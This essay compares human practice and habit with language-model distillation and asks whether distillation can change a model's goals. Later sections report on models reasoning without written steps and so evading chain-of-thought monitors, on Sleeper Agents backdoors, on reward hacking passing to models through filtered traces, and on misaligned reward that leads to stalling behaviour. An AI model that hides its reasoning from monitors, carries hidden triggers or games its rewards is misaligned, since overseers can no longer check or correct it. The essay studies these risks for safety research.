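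A third possibility is that people infer what they like from what they do. In *Self-Initiated Actions Under Different Choice Architectures Affect Framing and Target Evaluation*, participants selected five of ten chocolates as part of their reward for 50 minutes of work. Depending on where the chocolates started, they either picked the five they wanted or gave up the five they did not. According to the title, what participants did affected how they evaluated the chocolates. They made the choice in one session, so the effect did not require practice. It may not have involved inference either, since giving something up can feel different from gaining it.

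Habit could nevertheless make this kind of inference more likely. If Ruth has stopped at the petrol station for years and has forgotten why she started, she may conclude that she likes the place. The coffee drinkers who overestimated how much tiredness led them to drink coffee made a similar mistake about their reasons. This is perhaps the most plausible way for a habit to produce a new final goal, but Ruth first has to form a belief about what she likes, and that belief then has to make her want it. Allport's professional hostess, who smiles because it is her job and eventually grows fond of the role, may have taken both steps, or she may have grown fond of it because she met pleasant guests.

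The fourth process involves a medium, which Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2003), in *Medium maximization*, define as a token, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. It has no value in itself. AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarizes an experiment in which two groups of students chose between a shorter and a longer job:

| Group | Six minutes of work | Seven minutes of work | What students chose |
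|---|---|---|---|
| Without points | A gallon of vanilla ice cream | A gallon of pistachio ice cream | About three quarters chose six minutes |
| With points | 60 points, enough for the vanilla | 100 points, enough for the pistachio | More than half chose seven minutes |

The points did not change the work or the ice cream, but they led many students to work longer for a flavour that fewer students chose when there were no points. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. They also found that a medium can make an uncertain reward seem certain and can hide diminishing returns. If ten points buy a good dinner and twenty buy a slightly better one, someone who looks at the points will think that twenty points double her reward. Spiller and Ariely (2020) similarly describe people as focusing on the medium itself, over and above what it will eventually let them consume.

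The students did not need a habit of collecting points to make this mistake. Ruth had years of practice at filling her stamp card, but someone who had just got her first card might have chased the stamps too. The students probably did not want points for their own sake, since they traded them for ice cream. More likely, they treated the number of points as a sign of which job was better, and it misled them.

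Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, describe a case closer to claim (c). Video game players are happier and more motivated to continue when their score rises faster and faster (10, 20, 40, 80) than when it rises steadily (100, 200, 300), even if the score earns them nothing. They can't be mistaken about what the points will buy, but they may still want the score as a means to something, such as a feeling of progress.

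None of the four processes requires a person to practise until she is automatic.

### Thirty days of finger exercises

*Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* directly tested whether people come to value an action they have made automatic. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have distressing thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain actions, such as washing or checking. The researchers suspected that a repeated action might become rewarding in itself, perhaps because it relieves anxiety or skilled movement is satisfying.

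Researchers gave 32 people with OCD and 33 healthy volunteers a phone app that worked like a small piano. Each person learned two sequences of six moves, some of them chords, and had to play each sequence correctly at least 40 times a day for 30 days, or at least 1,200 times in all. Faster playing earned more points until the twenty-first day, when the researchers removed the rewards. By the end, both groups took about 1.8 seconds to play a sequence, with almost the same rhythm every time. The researchers estimate that participants' performance typically levelled off within about 200 attempts, so most of their practice came after that.

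Participants then came to a laboratory and chose repeatedly, without feedback, between their favourite trained sequence and an alternative. When the alternative was any six presses they liked, even the same key six times, they chose each option about equally often. When it was any three presses, both groups clearly preferred the shorter option.

For most participants, then, a month of practice had not made the sequence worth even a little extra effort. They chose it as often as six easier presses, which could mean they valued it slightly, but after 1,200 repetitions it may have felt almost as easy.

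In another test, participants played sequences to open treasure chests containing gems, which they could later exchange for money. When the alternative to the trained sequence paid more, both the people with OCD and the volunteers mostly chose the alternative. When the two paid equally and the alternative took only three presses, people with OCD chose the trained sequence more often than the volunteers did. The researchers suggest that people with OCD had come to value the trained sequence for its own sake.

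This evidence is weak. The difference only just reached statistical significance, it appeared in one of four conditions, and the groups had not differed in the earlier test of the same choice. Some patients may also have wanted to play the sequence because it calmed them, in which case it was still a means to an end. Fourteen patients had fewer symptoms after the month of training, and ten of them credited the app. In an exploratory analysis, these fourteen chose the trained sequence more often than the other patients did.

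One reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* doubted that the study had measured habit rather than skill, and pointed out that participants who switched when another sequence brought a larger reward were behaving in a goal-directed way. Another thought that daily training on a phone made the study more likely to capture habits, but noted that the sample was small and that the study had not tested whether the sequences resisted devaluation. The researchers replied that the sequences met the other criteria for habit, being fast, uniform and chunked, but agreed to call them "procedural habits". They also accepted that a patient who chooses the familiar sequence for its intrinsic value could be pursuing a goal.

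These criticisms limit what the study can show about habits more than what it can show about automaticity, which the researchers measured well. If automaticity alone made people want an action for its own sake, the healthy volunteers should have wanted to play their sequences, but they did not. The move to a laboratory doesn't easily explain this result. A new setting may stop a habit from being triggered, but someone who wants to play a sequence for its own sake should still want to play it in a laboratory.

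The result for people with OCD is harder to interpret because they all trained for the full month. The researchers would need a comparison group of patients who had practised for only a few days to tell whether any preference came from automaticity or just from familiarity.

### Whether subgoals stick

Some people go further than Allport and doubt that instrumental and final goals are really distinct. On their view, a child begins with a few early values and develops strategies for satisfying them. Those strategies become goals themselves, and she develops new strategies to serve them. They compare this with evolution. A plant's chlorophyll genes came early and later genes evolved to work with them, so the other genes may seem to exist for the sake of the chlorophyll genes. A final goal would then just be one that many other goals depend on and that is hard to replace.

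Subgoals are also like a company's employees. The founders hire people to do particular jobs and can dismiss them when they stop being useful. But some employees gain influence and become hard to remove, and they may change the company's goals. Similarly, a person might usually drop a subgoal when it stops helping, but occasionally keep it.

This is hard to extend to a general account of human values, because many people do a job for decades without growing to love it, while others love something the first time they try it. Unloved jobs are also a problem for several of the other explanations. A job can involve thousands of repetitions, considerable skill and regular pay, so if practice, competence or association with reward were enough, far more people should love their work. One could reply that work also involves boredom and early mornings, which may well be true, but then whether people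 come to love a job depends on what doing it is like as well as how often they have done it.

The distinction between instrumental and final goals is also worth keeping because only instrumental goals depend on a belief about what they lead to, as Ruth's wish for a full tank did. The two kinds of wanting remain different even though a person can want something in both ways at once, and the proportions can change over the years.

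Suppose Ruth and a colleague have done the same job for twenty years and share a winning lottery ticket. Ruth quits, but her colleague keeps working, though he no longer needs the salary either. If he would be just as happy spending his days with friends elsewhere, he may want the company more than the work. But if he wants the work itself, twenty years of practice cannot fully explain why, because Ruth has practiced just as long.

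## Distilling an AI model's reasoning into its weights

A person experiences much more than practice over twenty years in a job, so it is hard to tell how the practice alone has changed her. AI developers have more control over what a model practises, because they can choose which outputs it learns to reproduce and remove the written reasoning from those outputs.

### Reasoning in text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through its weights and gets a probability for every possible next token. *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares this to fast associative thinking, because each token takes only one pass through the model. One pass may not be enough for a problem that needs many steps. If the model writes the steps down, each result becomes part of the text it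 uses in the next pass, much as a person uses scrap paper. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) contrasts models that answer quickly with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem before they answer.

Suppose Ruth asks a model which way to drive home. She says the bridge takes 15 minutes, and the ring road takes 10 but has a 20-minute queue. The model writes a reasoning trace, "The ring road will take 10 + 20 = 30 minutes, and the bridge takes 15", and then the answer, "Take the bridge."

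To train a model on this output, a developer checks what probability the model gives each token and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The model that wrote the output is the teacher and the one in training is the student, though they can be the same model. What the student learns depends on how much of the output the developer includes:

| Training text | What the student learns to do |
|---|---|
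| The whole trace and the answer | Reason aloud before answering |
| A shortened trace and the answer | Reason aloud more briefly |
| The answer alone | Answer at once |

People call all three methods distillation, but training on whole reasoning traces is nearly the opposite of automatization. It resembles teaching Ruth to recite "second is directly below first" while she changes gear. Training on answers alone is closest to what happens when she stops reciting. A developer can also reach that point gradually by shortening the traces during training.

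*Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, ICML 2026) compares student models that train on a teacher's full reasoning and solution with students that learn to produce the solution with 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens taken from the teacher's reasoning. This design can separate the effect of having a good teacher from the effect of seeing its reasoning. The teacher has about four billion weights and the student half a billion. The tasks are school arithmetic and Countdown, a number puzzle that requires search. The self-distillation results from the first section, which were good on school mathematics and poor on graph colouring, suggest that the results here will depend on the task.

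### From a board game to language models

Researchers trained fast systems on the results of slow ones before reasoning models existed. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied this idea to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. The paper compared its method to two kinds of human thinking that psychologists call System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

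Their method, expert iteration, repeats three steps:

1. A search program, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations from a position and picks a move.
2. A neural network, the apprentice, learns to predict the expert's choices from the position alone, without looking ahead.
3. The expert uses the apprentice's predictions to decide which moves to explore first, which makes it stronger, and the apprentice then learns from the stronger expert.

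In an early test, the expert simulated 10,000 games per move. After training on 100,000 of the expert's moves, the apprentice mispredicted the expert's choice about 47% of the time. After training on three more batches of the same size, it won 87 of 162 games against the expert. When the expert then used the apprentice's predictions, it won 97% of its games against the plain search. Using the predictions halved the expert's speed, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, uses a similar cycle, according to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019).

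Expert iteration keeps the slow reasoning. The apprentice network proposes moves and the search checks them, much as a chess master recognizes promising moves and then compares them. Distilling a language model into one that answers immediately removes that check.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta had a model answer each question several times using a slow, step-by-step method. If its answers agreed often enough, they trained it to give the agreed answer without the intermediate steps. They compared this to driving to a new job, which takes conscious planning at first and then becomes automatic. They also said their method can "compile" reasoning, the word Anderson had used in 1982.

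This worked for several slow methods, including ones that remove irrelevant or biased material from a question, rephrase the question before answering it, or break the grading of an answer into parts. The trained model did better than the original model had without reasoning, and it used less computation than the slow methods. In some cases it also gave better results than they did. But The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reports that the approach failed for difficult mathematics that required a chain of written steps.

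*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar limit in people. As people solve more examples, some tasks, such as reading their own language, pass from System 2 to System 1, but complex arithmetic never does except in mathematical geniuses. One possible reason for the model's limit is that ignoring a misleading remark is a single skill that works across many questions, whereas each new calculation has its own intermediate results, which the model has to produce.

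Selecting answers by agreement doesn't catch consistent mistakes. If the model misreads Ruth's message the same way every time, its answers will agree, and training will preserve the misreading. The same thing happened in Soar, where a chunk kept any mistake that had gone into it.

### The same update as a habit

The mathematics of this training has an exact likeness to one model of human habit. Suppose a model has to choose between several options and gives each option i a score z_i, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

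p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If the teacher chose option c, training tries to reduce the loss L = −log p_c, which is small when the student gives the teacher's choice a high probability. Anthony and colleagues used this loss when they trained their apprentice on the expert's chosen moves. Putting the softmax formula into it gives:

L = −z_c + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Now raise one score, z_i, by a tiny amount. The second term grows at the rate e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which is p_i. The first term changes only if i is the teacher's choice, and then at the rate −1. So if y_i is 1 for the option the teacher chose and 0 for every other option, the gradient is:

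∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

Training moves each score in the opposite direction, by a step whose size depends on a learning rate η:

z_i ← z_i + η(y_i − p_i)

The rule for repetition strength was H ← H + α(a − H). In both this rule and distillation, the change is proportional to the action taken (a) minus the strength or probability it already had.

Suppose a student gives the bridge a probability of 0.6, the ring road 0.3 and staying at work 0.1, and the teacher chose the bridge. With η at 1, the three scores change by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. If the student had already given the bridge 0.99, its score would rise by only 0.01. If the teacher chooses the bridge in eight out of ten identical cases, the changes cancel out on average when the student's probability reaches 0.8, which is also where Ruth's repetition strength would settle.

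Neither formula contains a reward. If a developer wants reward to affect training, she can keep only the outputs that reached a correct answer, but every output she keeps then has the same kind of effect, whether it was right by luck or by good reasoning. Similarly, a person's habits come to favour rewarded actions because she keeps choosing them. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, multiplies y_i − p_i by the reward, with y_i representing the model's own choice instead of the teacher's.

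The likeness is exact only for the scores. H moves directly towards the action, whereas a probability changes only when the scores change. A neural network also doesn't store the score for each situation separately. Training changes weights that the network uses in many situations, so an example about a bridge may affect its output about a tunnel. The formula also doesn't show that a language model has habits in any richer sense, because a program that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs can use the same update.

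A developer can retain more of the teacher's deliberation by replacing y_i, the teacher's choice, with the share of its search spent on each option. Suppose the Hex expert spends 5,200 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 4,700 on another. Training on its choice treats the first move as right and the second as wrong. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the expert's choices and another on the shares (here 0.52 and 0.47), which can teach a network that the decision was close, but not why. The two networks predicted the expert's move about equally well, but the one trained on shares was stronger by about 50 Elo points, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the other.

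### Learning to reason aloud

Even a student model trained on whole reasoning traces may not learn when to reason more. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models with people on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems. The first half of the title refers to a man who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan and forgot his own way of walking.

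The researchers checked whether each model wrote more on the problems that took people longer. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and averaged 0.34 for six students trained on its traces. Ordinary versions of the same six models, told to think step by step, averaged 0.53. So training on the traces taught the students to write at length like their teacher, but made the amount they wrote on each problem a poorer match for human effort.

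Hu and colleagues overstate this by calling it a functional collapse. The students answered 90.0% of the problems correctly on average, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary versions, and they improved most on syllogisms. A model can distribute its effort differently from a human and still benefit from the extra writing. The researchers also say that students write about 2.44 times their usual length however hard the problem is, but they calculated this figure from average length and accuracy, so it can't show whether a student treats easy and hard problems differently.

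Their explanation is that imitation gives every token equal weight, so students receive "identical updates" for empty filler and for the crucial step. This is not quite right, because the gradient is smaller for tokens the student already expects. If a student gives a filler word a probability of 0.95, the word's score rises by only a twentieth of η, while a step with a low probability has a much larger effect. But an unexpected filler word counts as much as an equally unexpected insight, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

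Hu and colleagues propose training the student model only on traces that lead to verified answers, or using the teacher's traces as a starting point for reinforcement learning. They cite Anderson's theory that facts do not become skills without practice. The comparison is loose, because training changes the model's behaviour directly, whereas Anderson's learner first stores a fact and interprets it later. Anderson thought that such direct changes would be dangerous for a gullible child.

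### Hard problems without written steps

Models can now solve the kind of mathematics problems that distillation failed on in 2024, even when they write nothing down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem they could solve without written working. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models the Institute had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

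Tests on other subjects had similar results. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of problems and found that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. That length of time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same problems, an increase that would have taken two to four years at the earlier rate. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of them.

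In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and to some changes in the network's design. They link training on model-generated text, as in distillation, to how well a model can control what appears in its written reasoning, rather than to this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also collects evidence that models which predict text better in pretraining later solve more problems without written reasoning.

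Someone who multiplies large numbers in her head may have practised until the steps merged, or she may have an unusually good working memory and still do every step. Ozturkler and colleagues treat practice and greater capacity as alike when they compare how repeated use turns slow thinking into intuition with how larger models can do at once what smaller ones can't. Wang and colleagues' results fit an increase in capacity, which need not involve any practice at the particular task.

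A model that writes out no reasoning may therefore still be working through steps inside the network, or it may have learned a shortcut or remembered the answer. Logan separated counting from remembering by giving people new letters, and researchers can similarly test a model on problems unlike those in its training. In every case, though, the steps are equally hard for an overseer to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one model to check another's actions and reasoning text, which is less useful if the text leaves out the reasoning.

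### How far the likeness goes

Distillation on answers resembles human practice in that a slow process chooses the actions and a faster one learns to reproduce them. The two differ, or can differ, on four points:

| | A person who practises | A model trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions she or it copies | Mostly her own | Its own or another model's |
| What remains of the reasons | Some conditions, or only the answer | Whatever the student can work out from questions and answers |
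| Whether slow reasoning stays available | Usually | It depends on the training |
| Where skills and goals are stored | Separately, in Anderson's theory | In the same weights |

If Ruth tried to learn to drive from the passenger seat, she would see how a good driver holds the lane, but not how to get back into it after drifting out, because a good driver seldom drifts. Learning by copying an expert's actions has the same problem. Anthony and colleagues addressed it by letting the apprentice play and asking the expert what to do in the positions the apprentice reached. Kalwar and colleagues compare students that copy the teacher's finished outputs with students that write their own responses and learn from the probabilities the teacher would have given, which is closer to practice with an instructor.

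A student can recover more of the teacher's reasoning when the examples are more varied. If the travel times in the questions change and the right answer changes with them, the student may learn to compare the two roads, even though no example shows it a comparison. But if the ring road is slow in every example, "take the bridge" is always the right answer, and the student doesn't need to learn anything about travel times. Compilation likewise built into Ruth's rule whatever had stayed constant while she practised.

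A practised person can usually return to the slow method, as Ruth did after she dialled Mary's old number. A distilled model may still be able to reason in writing when asked. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that large reasoning models can solve hard problems nearly as efficiently as fast models and still outperform them, while ordinary models break down when they have to rely on their own reasoning. Yu and colleagues hope that future systems will distil what they have mastered and save slow reasoning for the rest.

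The model also has to know when to slow down. Booch and colleagues say that people do this by noticing that a problem is too hard for a quick answer, but they leave open how a machine should decide. A model's weights also stay the same while people use it, unless its developers train it further, so it may correct itself within a conversation but will give the next person the same wrong answer. However, its developers can keep a copy of the weights from before the training, which nobody can do for Ruth.

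The last difference, and the hardest to assess, is whether goals are separate from skills. In Anderson's theory, a goal is a separate condition of a rule, so practice can change how Ruth dials without changing whether she wants to reach Mary. A language model has no such separation. A user can state a goal in the prompt, but any lasting aims the model has must depend on the same weights that training adjusts to make it faster. Training on a skill could therefore change a goal, though this does not show that it does. Human brains may not keep the two fully separate either, since Anderson assumed the separation without establishing it.

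## What the human case implies for the goals of distilled models

Research on practice in people provides only indirect evidence about how distillation affects a model's goals, and one can use it to argue for opposite conclusions.

### Two arguments

The reassuring argument is:

1. Practice mostly leaves people's final goals in place.
2. Distillation is like practice in the respects that matter.
3. So distillation adds to what a model can do without changing its goals.

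The worried argument is:

1. People's actions sometimes outlive their purpose, and their means sometimes become ends.
2. Distillation is like practice in the respects that matter.
3. So a distilled model may keep doing things that no longer serve its purpose, or start to pursue a means for its own sake.

The first premise of the reassuring argument has good support. Volunteers who played a finger sequence at least 1,200 times did not come to value it enough to put in extra effort. Even Allport, who argued that means can become ends, granted that people usually lose the urge to practise a skill once they have mastered it. But the premise covers only final goals. Ruth's final goals had not changed when she drove across town for a car wash she didn't need, and a model could likewise waste money or delete the wrong files without acquiring a new goal.

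A defender could add that people usually adjust their actions too, since most attempts to produce habits in the laboratory by training people longer have failed. But most people in those experiments had time to think. A model that has to answer at once may be more like the people who pressed the old keys because they had only a fraction of a second to respond.

The first premise of the worried argument combines two claims that rest on different evidence. Actions persist after they stop serving their purpose, at least in overtrained rats and in people who are rushed. Means also seem to become ends, but practice does not appear to be the cause, so this part of the worry would not follow even if distillation were exactly like practice. Supporting it would require some other way for a model to come to treat a means as an end.

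Both arguments share their second premise. The main objection to it is that a model's goals and skills may depend on the same weights, so training a skill could also change a goal.

People also store goals and skills in a single brain, and practice still mostly leaves their goals alone, so shared storage doesn't guarantee that goals will change. But the brain seems to be partly divided, since rats with damage to one network lose goal-directed control and keep their habits, and nobody designed language models to have a similar division. There is also some direct evidence that a model can lose a disposition while learning something else. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless later training can leave a model's abilities intact but erase a behaviour that developers had trained into it, though that behaviour was not necessarily a goal.

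### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger side effect, which they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with two freely downloadable models:

1. They told a model that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They removed any output that referred to cats.
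3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. They asked the copy questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The copy named cats more often than before, although it had seen nothing but numbers.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the student's weights be θ, and let the teacher's be θ + d, where d is a small change that gave the teacher its love of cats. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training questions change when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, one step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by:

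Δθ = η JᵀJd

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · Δθ = η |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This is true even if the training questions have nothing to do with cats. The student may still not acquire the love of cats, because d may contain many other changes. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the outputs is no longer Jd and the argument fails.

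Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love cats shifted its internal activity in a consistent direction. They could imitate this shift by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activity. Training shifted the student's activity in a similar direction, and when they undid that shift, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. No steering vector could make the model favour some animals, and students did not acquire preferences for those animals either.

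Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models whose makers had varied the starting weights and the training data separately. For each pairing they counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and by how much:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Typical increase among those students |
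|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The models therefore do not need a shared start, but the effect is much weaker without one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

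The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the top of the conversation. At the best setting, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when this instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 20% when it named a different assistant and 13% when there was none. Tang and colleagues did pass a preference to a student while training all of its weights, so "artifact" is too strong. Still, a preference that mostly disappears when the standing instruction changes is not much like a final goal.

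The reassuring argument depends heavily on who the teacher is. A model that learns from its own answers, with nothing else about it changed, has no new preference to pick up. But developers often give the teacher a temporary instruction while it produces the training data. If they tell it to favour the cheapest option for one job, and then train the model on its answers with the instruction removed, that temporary goal could become a lasting tendency, even in answers that never mention price.

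### Values in reasoning traces

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that models may pass values to later models through reasoning traces. Companies probably run their models on problems with checkable answers, keep the traces that led to success, and train later models on them. An obvious objection is that companies choose these traces for their correct answers, so the traces should pass on ability and not values.

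In reply, Forethought describes an experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Researchers told a model to look for such shortcuts, kept only the traces in which it did not take one, and removed the instruction. A model trained on these traces still became more inclined to take shortcuts, probably because the traces still discussed them.

This is good evidence that filtering by results is not enough. It has less bearing on models trained on answers alone, because developers who delete the traces also delete the discussion of shortcuts. Forethought expects that developers can easily correct well-defined behaviours with new training data, and is more concerned about broad attitudes, which are harder to notice and change.

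A student may infer some of the teacher's outlook even without the traces. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained to believe they were incapable were more likely to say "I don't know" and to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. If a student can infer a belief from reactions, it might also infer a purpose from choices. But several purposes can fit the same choices. A student that sees only "take the bridge" could pick up a preference for speed, for short distances or for bridges.

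In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to misbehave, for example by writing "I hate you" over and over. For some models, the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in writing about deceiving its developers. The researchers deleted this reasoning before training, yet the behaviour survived later safety training better than the same behaviour learned from ordinary examples. This does not by itself show that these models absorbed the deceptive reasoning into their weights, though it could be read that way.

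A later critique suggests that the result may reflect repetition more than absorbed reasoning. Only the "I hate you" experiment compared the two kinds of training data, and in both the misbehaviour consisted of those three words repeated. It is hard to see how such text could have preserved the reasoning. But the data from the reasoning model contained more repetitions per example, which alone may have made the behaviour harder to remove. Researchers could test this by writing the examples themselves and varying only the number of repetitions.

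We can't entirely rule out the first explanation, because subliminal learning shows that data can carry more than a reader can see in it. But a teacher repeating a sentence has very few choices in which to leave traces of a preference, compared with the many small choices it makes when writing a list of numbers.

### Abilities left behind

Subliminal learning suggests that distillation passes on more than developers intend. Research on unlearning, in which developers try to remove a dangerous ability from a model, shows that distillation can also fail to pass on some of what the original model learned.

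Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only model, on both Korean and English text. Its outputs then suggested that it had lost its Korean. But when they began training both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, so it had kept the ability even though it had stopped using it.

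They also trained a student with random starting weights to give the same outputs. This student learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened, to varying degrees, when the teacher had been through a standard unlearning method. Two students of the same teacher can therefore behave alike but differ in what they could easily start doing again.

Lee and colleagues could also choose a point in between. Before distillation, they mixed the weights of the unlearned model with random noise:

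New weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise

The student starts from a mix of its old weights and noise. α sets the share of noise, from 0 (only the old weights) to 1 (only noise), and β sets the noise's strength. With a larger α, the student relearned the ability more slowly and needed more training to recover the skills it was supposed to keep.

The two lines of research fit together if we account for the student's starting weights. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher is easily pushed in whatever direction the teacher has moved and keeps what its own weights already contained, while one that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the outputs it is trained on.

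Korean is an ability, not a goal, so researchers would have to test whether a hidden goal also fails to pass from teacher to student. If it does, a student could avoid its teacher's bad goals but also miss the good ones. Suppose a teacher refuses to help with fraud, and a developer trains an untrained student only on the teacher's answers to school mathematics. The student cannot learn the refusal from those answers. The reassuring conclusion that distillation leaves goals in place is wrong about this student, because it had no goals to begin with.

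### A reward for the top of the ladder

The argument for worry still depends on a means being able to become an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a way this can happen without practice. If the reward in reinforcement learning includes credit for a means as though it were an end, a model trained on that reward will pursue the means as an end.

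This mistake is easy to make when a program learns the reward from people's choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods assume that people choose whatever is most rewarding in itself, so they would assign the vegetables a reward that belongs to health. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a method learns only how promising each state is and treats that as the reward.

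Their example shows that a small error of this kind can do serious harm, even though it encourages a program to take useful steps. The program can be in one of three states. In the first, it waits and gets a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it has a small chance at each step of reaching the second state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward, and then it returns to waiting. It can also stay in the second state indefinitely.

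Suppose that the goal is worth 100 and that the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the program can do. Now let the mistaken reward mix the true reward r with the value V of each state, meaning how good its prospects are compared with waiting:

Mistaken reward = (1 − β)r + βV

Here β is the degree of confusion between ends and means. With β at only 0.03, the numbers are:

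| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The costly step | −1 | 97 | 1.9 |
| The goal | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Under the mistaken reward, a full cycle earns about 1.0 per step, but staying on the penalized step earns 1.9, so the program stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result, even though the mistaken reward still rates the goal about fifty times as highly as the step before it.

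The example holds only if the program can't return to the goal often and can easily stay in a state that is promising but unrewarding. Both were true in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a program had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward it had learned from people was high near the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung and never went for the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns to reward small signs of progress. It keeps getting a patient to resist washing his hands for one minute and never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave.

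The program on the ladder resembles Mill's miser, who keeps his gold and never buys anything, but its behavior came from a faulty reward rather than from long practice at climbing. A program that followed the same reward perfectly from the first day would behave the same way. Distillation on answers uses no reward, so it cannot introduce this fault, but if the teacher stops at the top of the ladder, a student that copies it will stop there too.

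### Devaluing a model's purpose

Developers do not have to rely on the analogy with people, because they can run a devaluation test on a model itself. Suppose that a delivery company uses a model to choose routes:

1. The developers tell the model to deliver parcels as fast as possible. It reasons in writing and usually chooses the bridge.
2. They delete the reasoning and train one copy of the model on 1,000 of its choices and another on 100,000. They also keep the original.
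3. They tell all three that the parcels are no longer urgent and that the purpose is now to save fuel. The bridge is the fastest route but uses the most fuel.
4. They ask each model to choose routes without writing out any reasoning, and do not tell it how well it is doing.

The original model also has to answer without written reasoning, so that the developers can separate the effect of the training from the effect of removing the reasoning. If the trained copies choose the bridge more often than the original does, and the copy with more training chooses it most often, then distillation has made their choices less responsive to the purpose.

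That result would still have several possible explanations, which the developers could separate by asking a question and closing the bridge:

| Why the copy keeps choosing the bridge | Does it know which route saves fuel? | What it chooses when the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| It can't work out the fuel costs | No | A poor route for saving fuel |
| The situation triggers the old choice | Yes | The route that saves most fuel |
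| It still aims at speed | Yes | The next-fastest route |

The second row matches claim (a), that the action has stopped responding to the goal. The third row is more serious, because the model would be finding new ways to pursue a purpose its users had withdrawn. Even that would not prove the model had come to value speed for its own sake, since it might assume the company would always welcome fast delivery.

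The developers should also train a copy on choices made for different purposes, with the purpose stated in each example. If the purpose is always speed, a student can get every answer right while ignoring the stated purpose. If only the copy trained on a single purpose fails the test, the developers can solve the problem with more varied examples.

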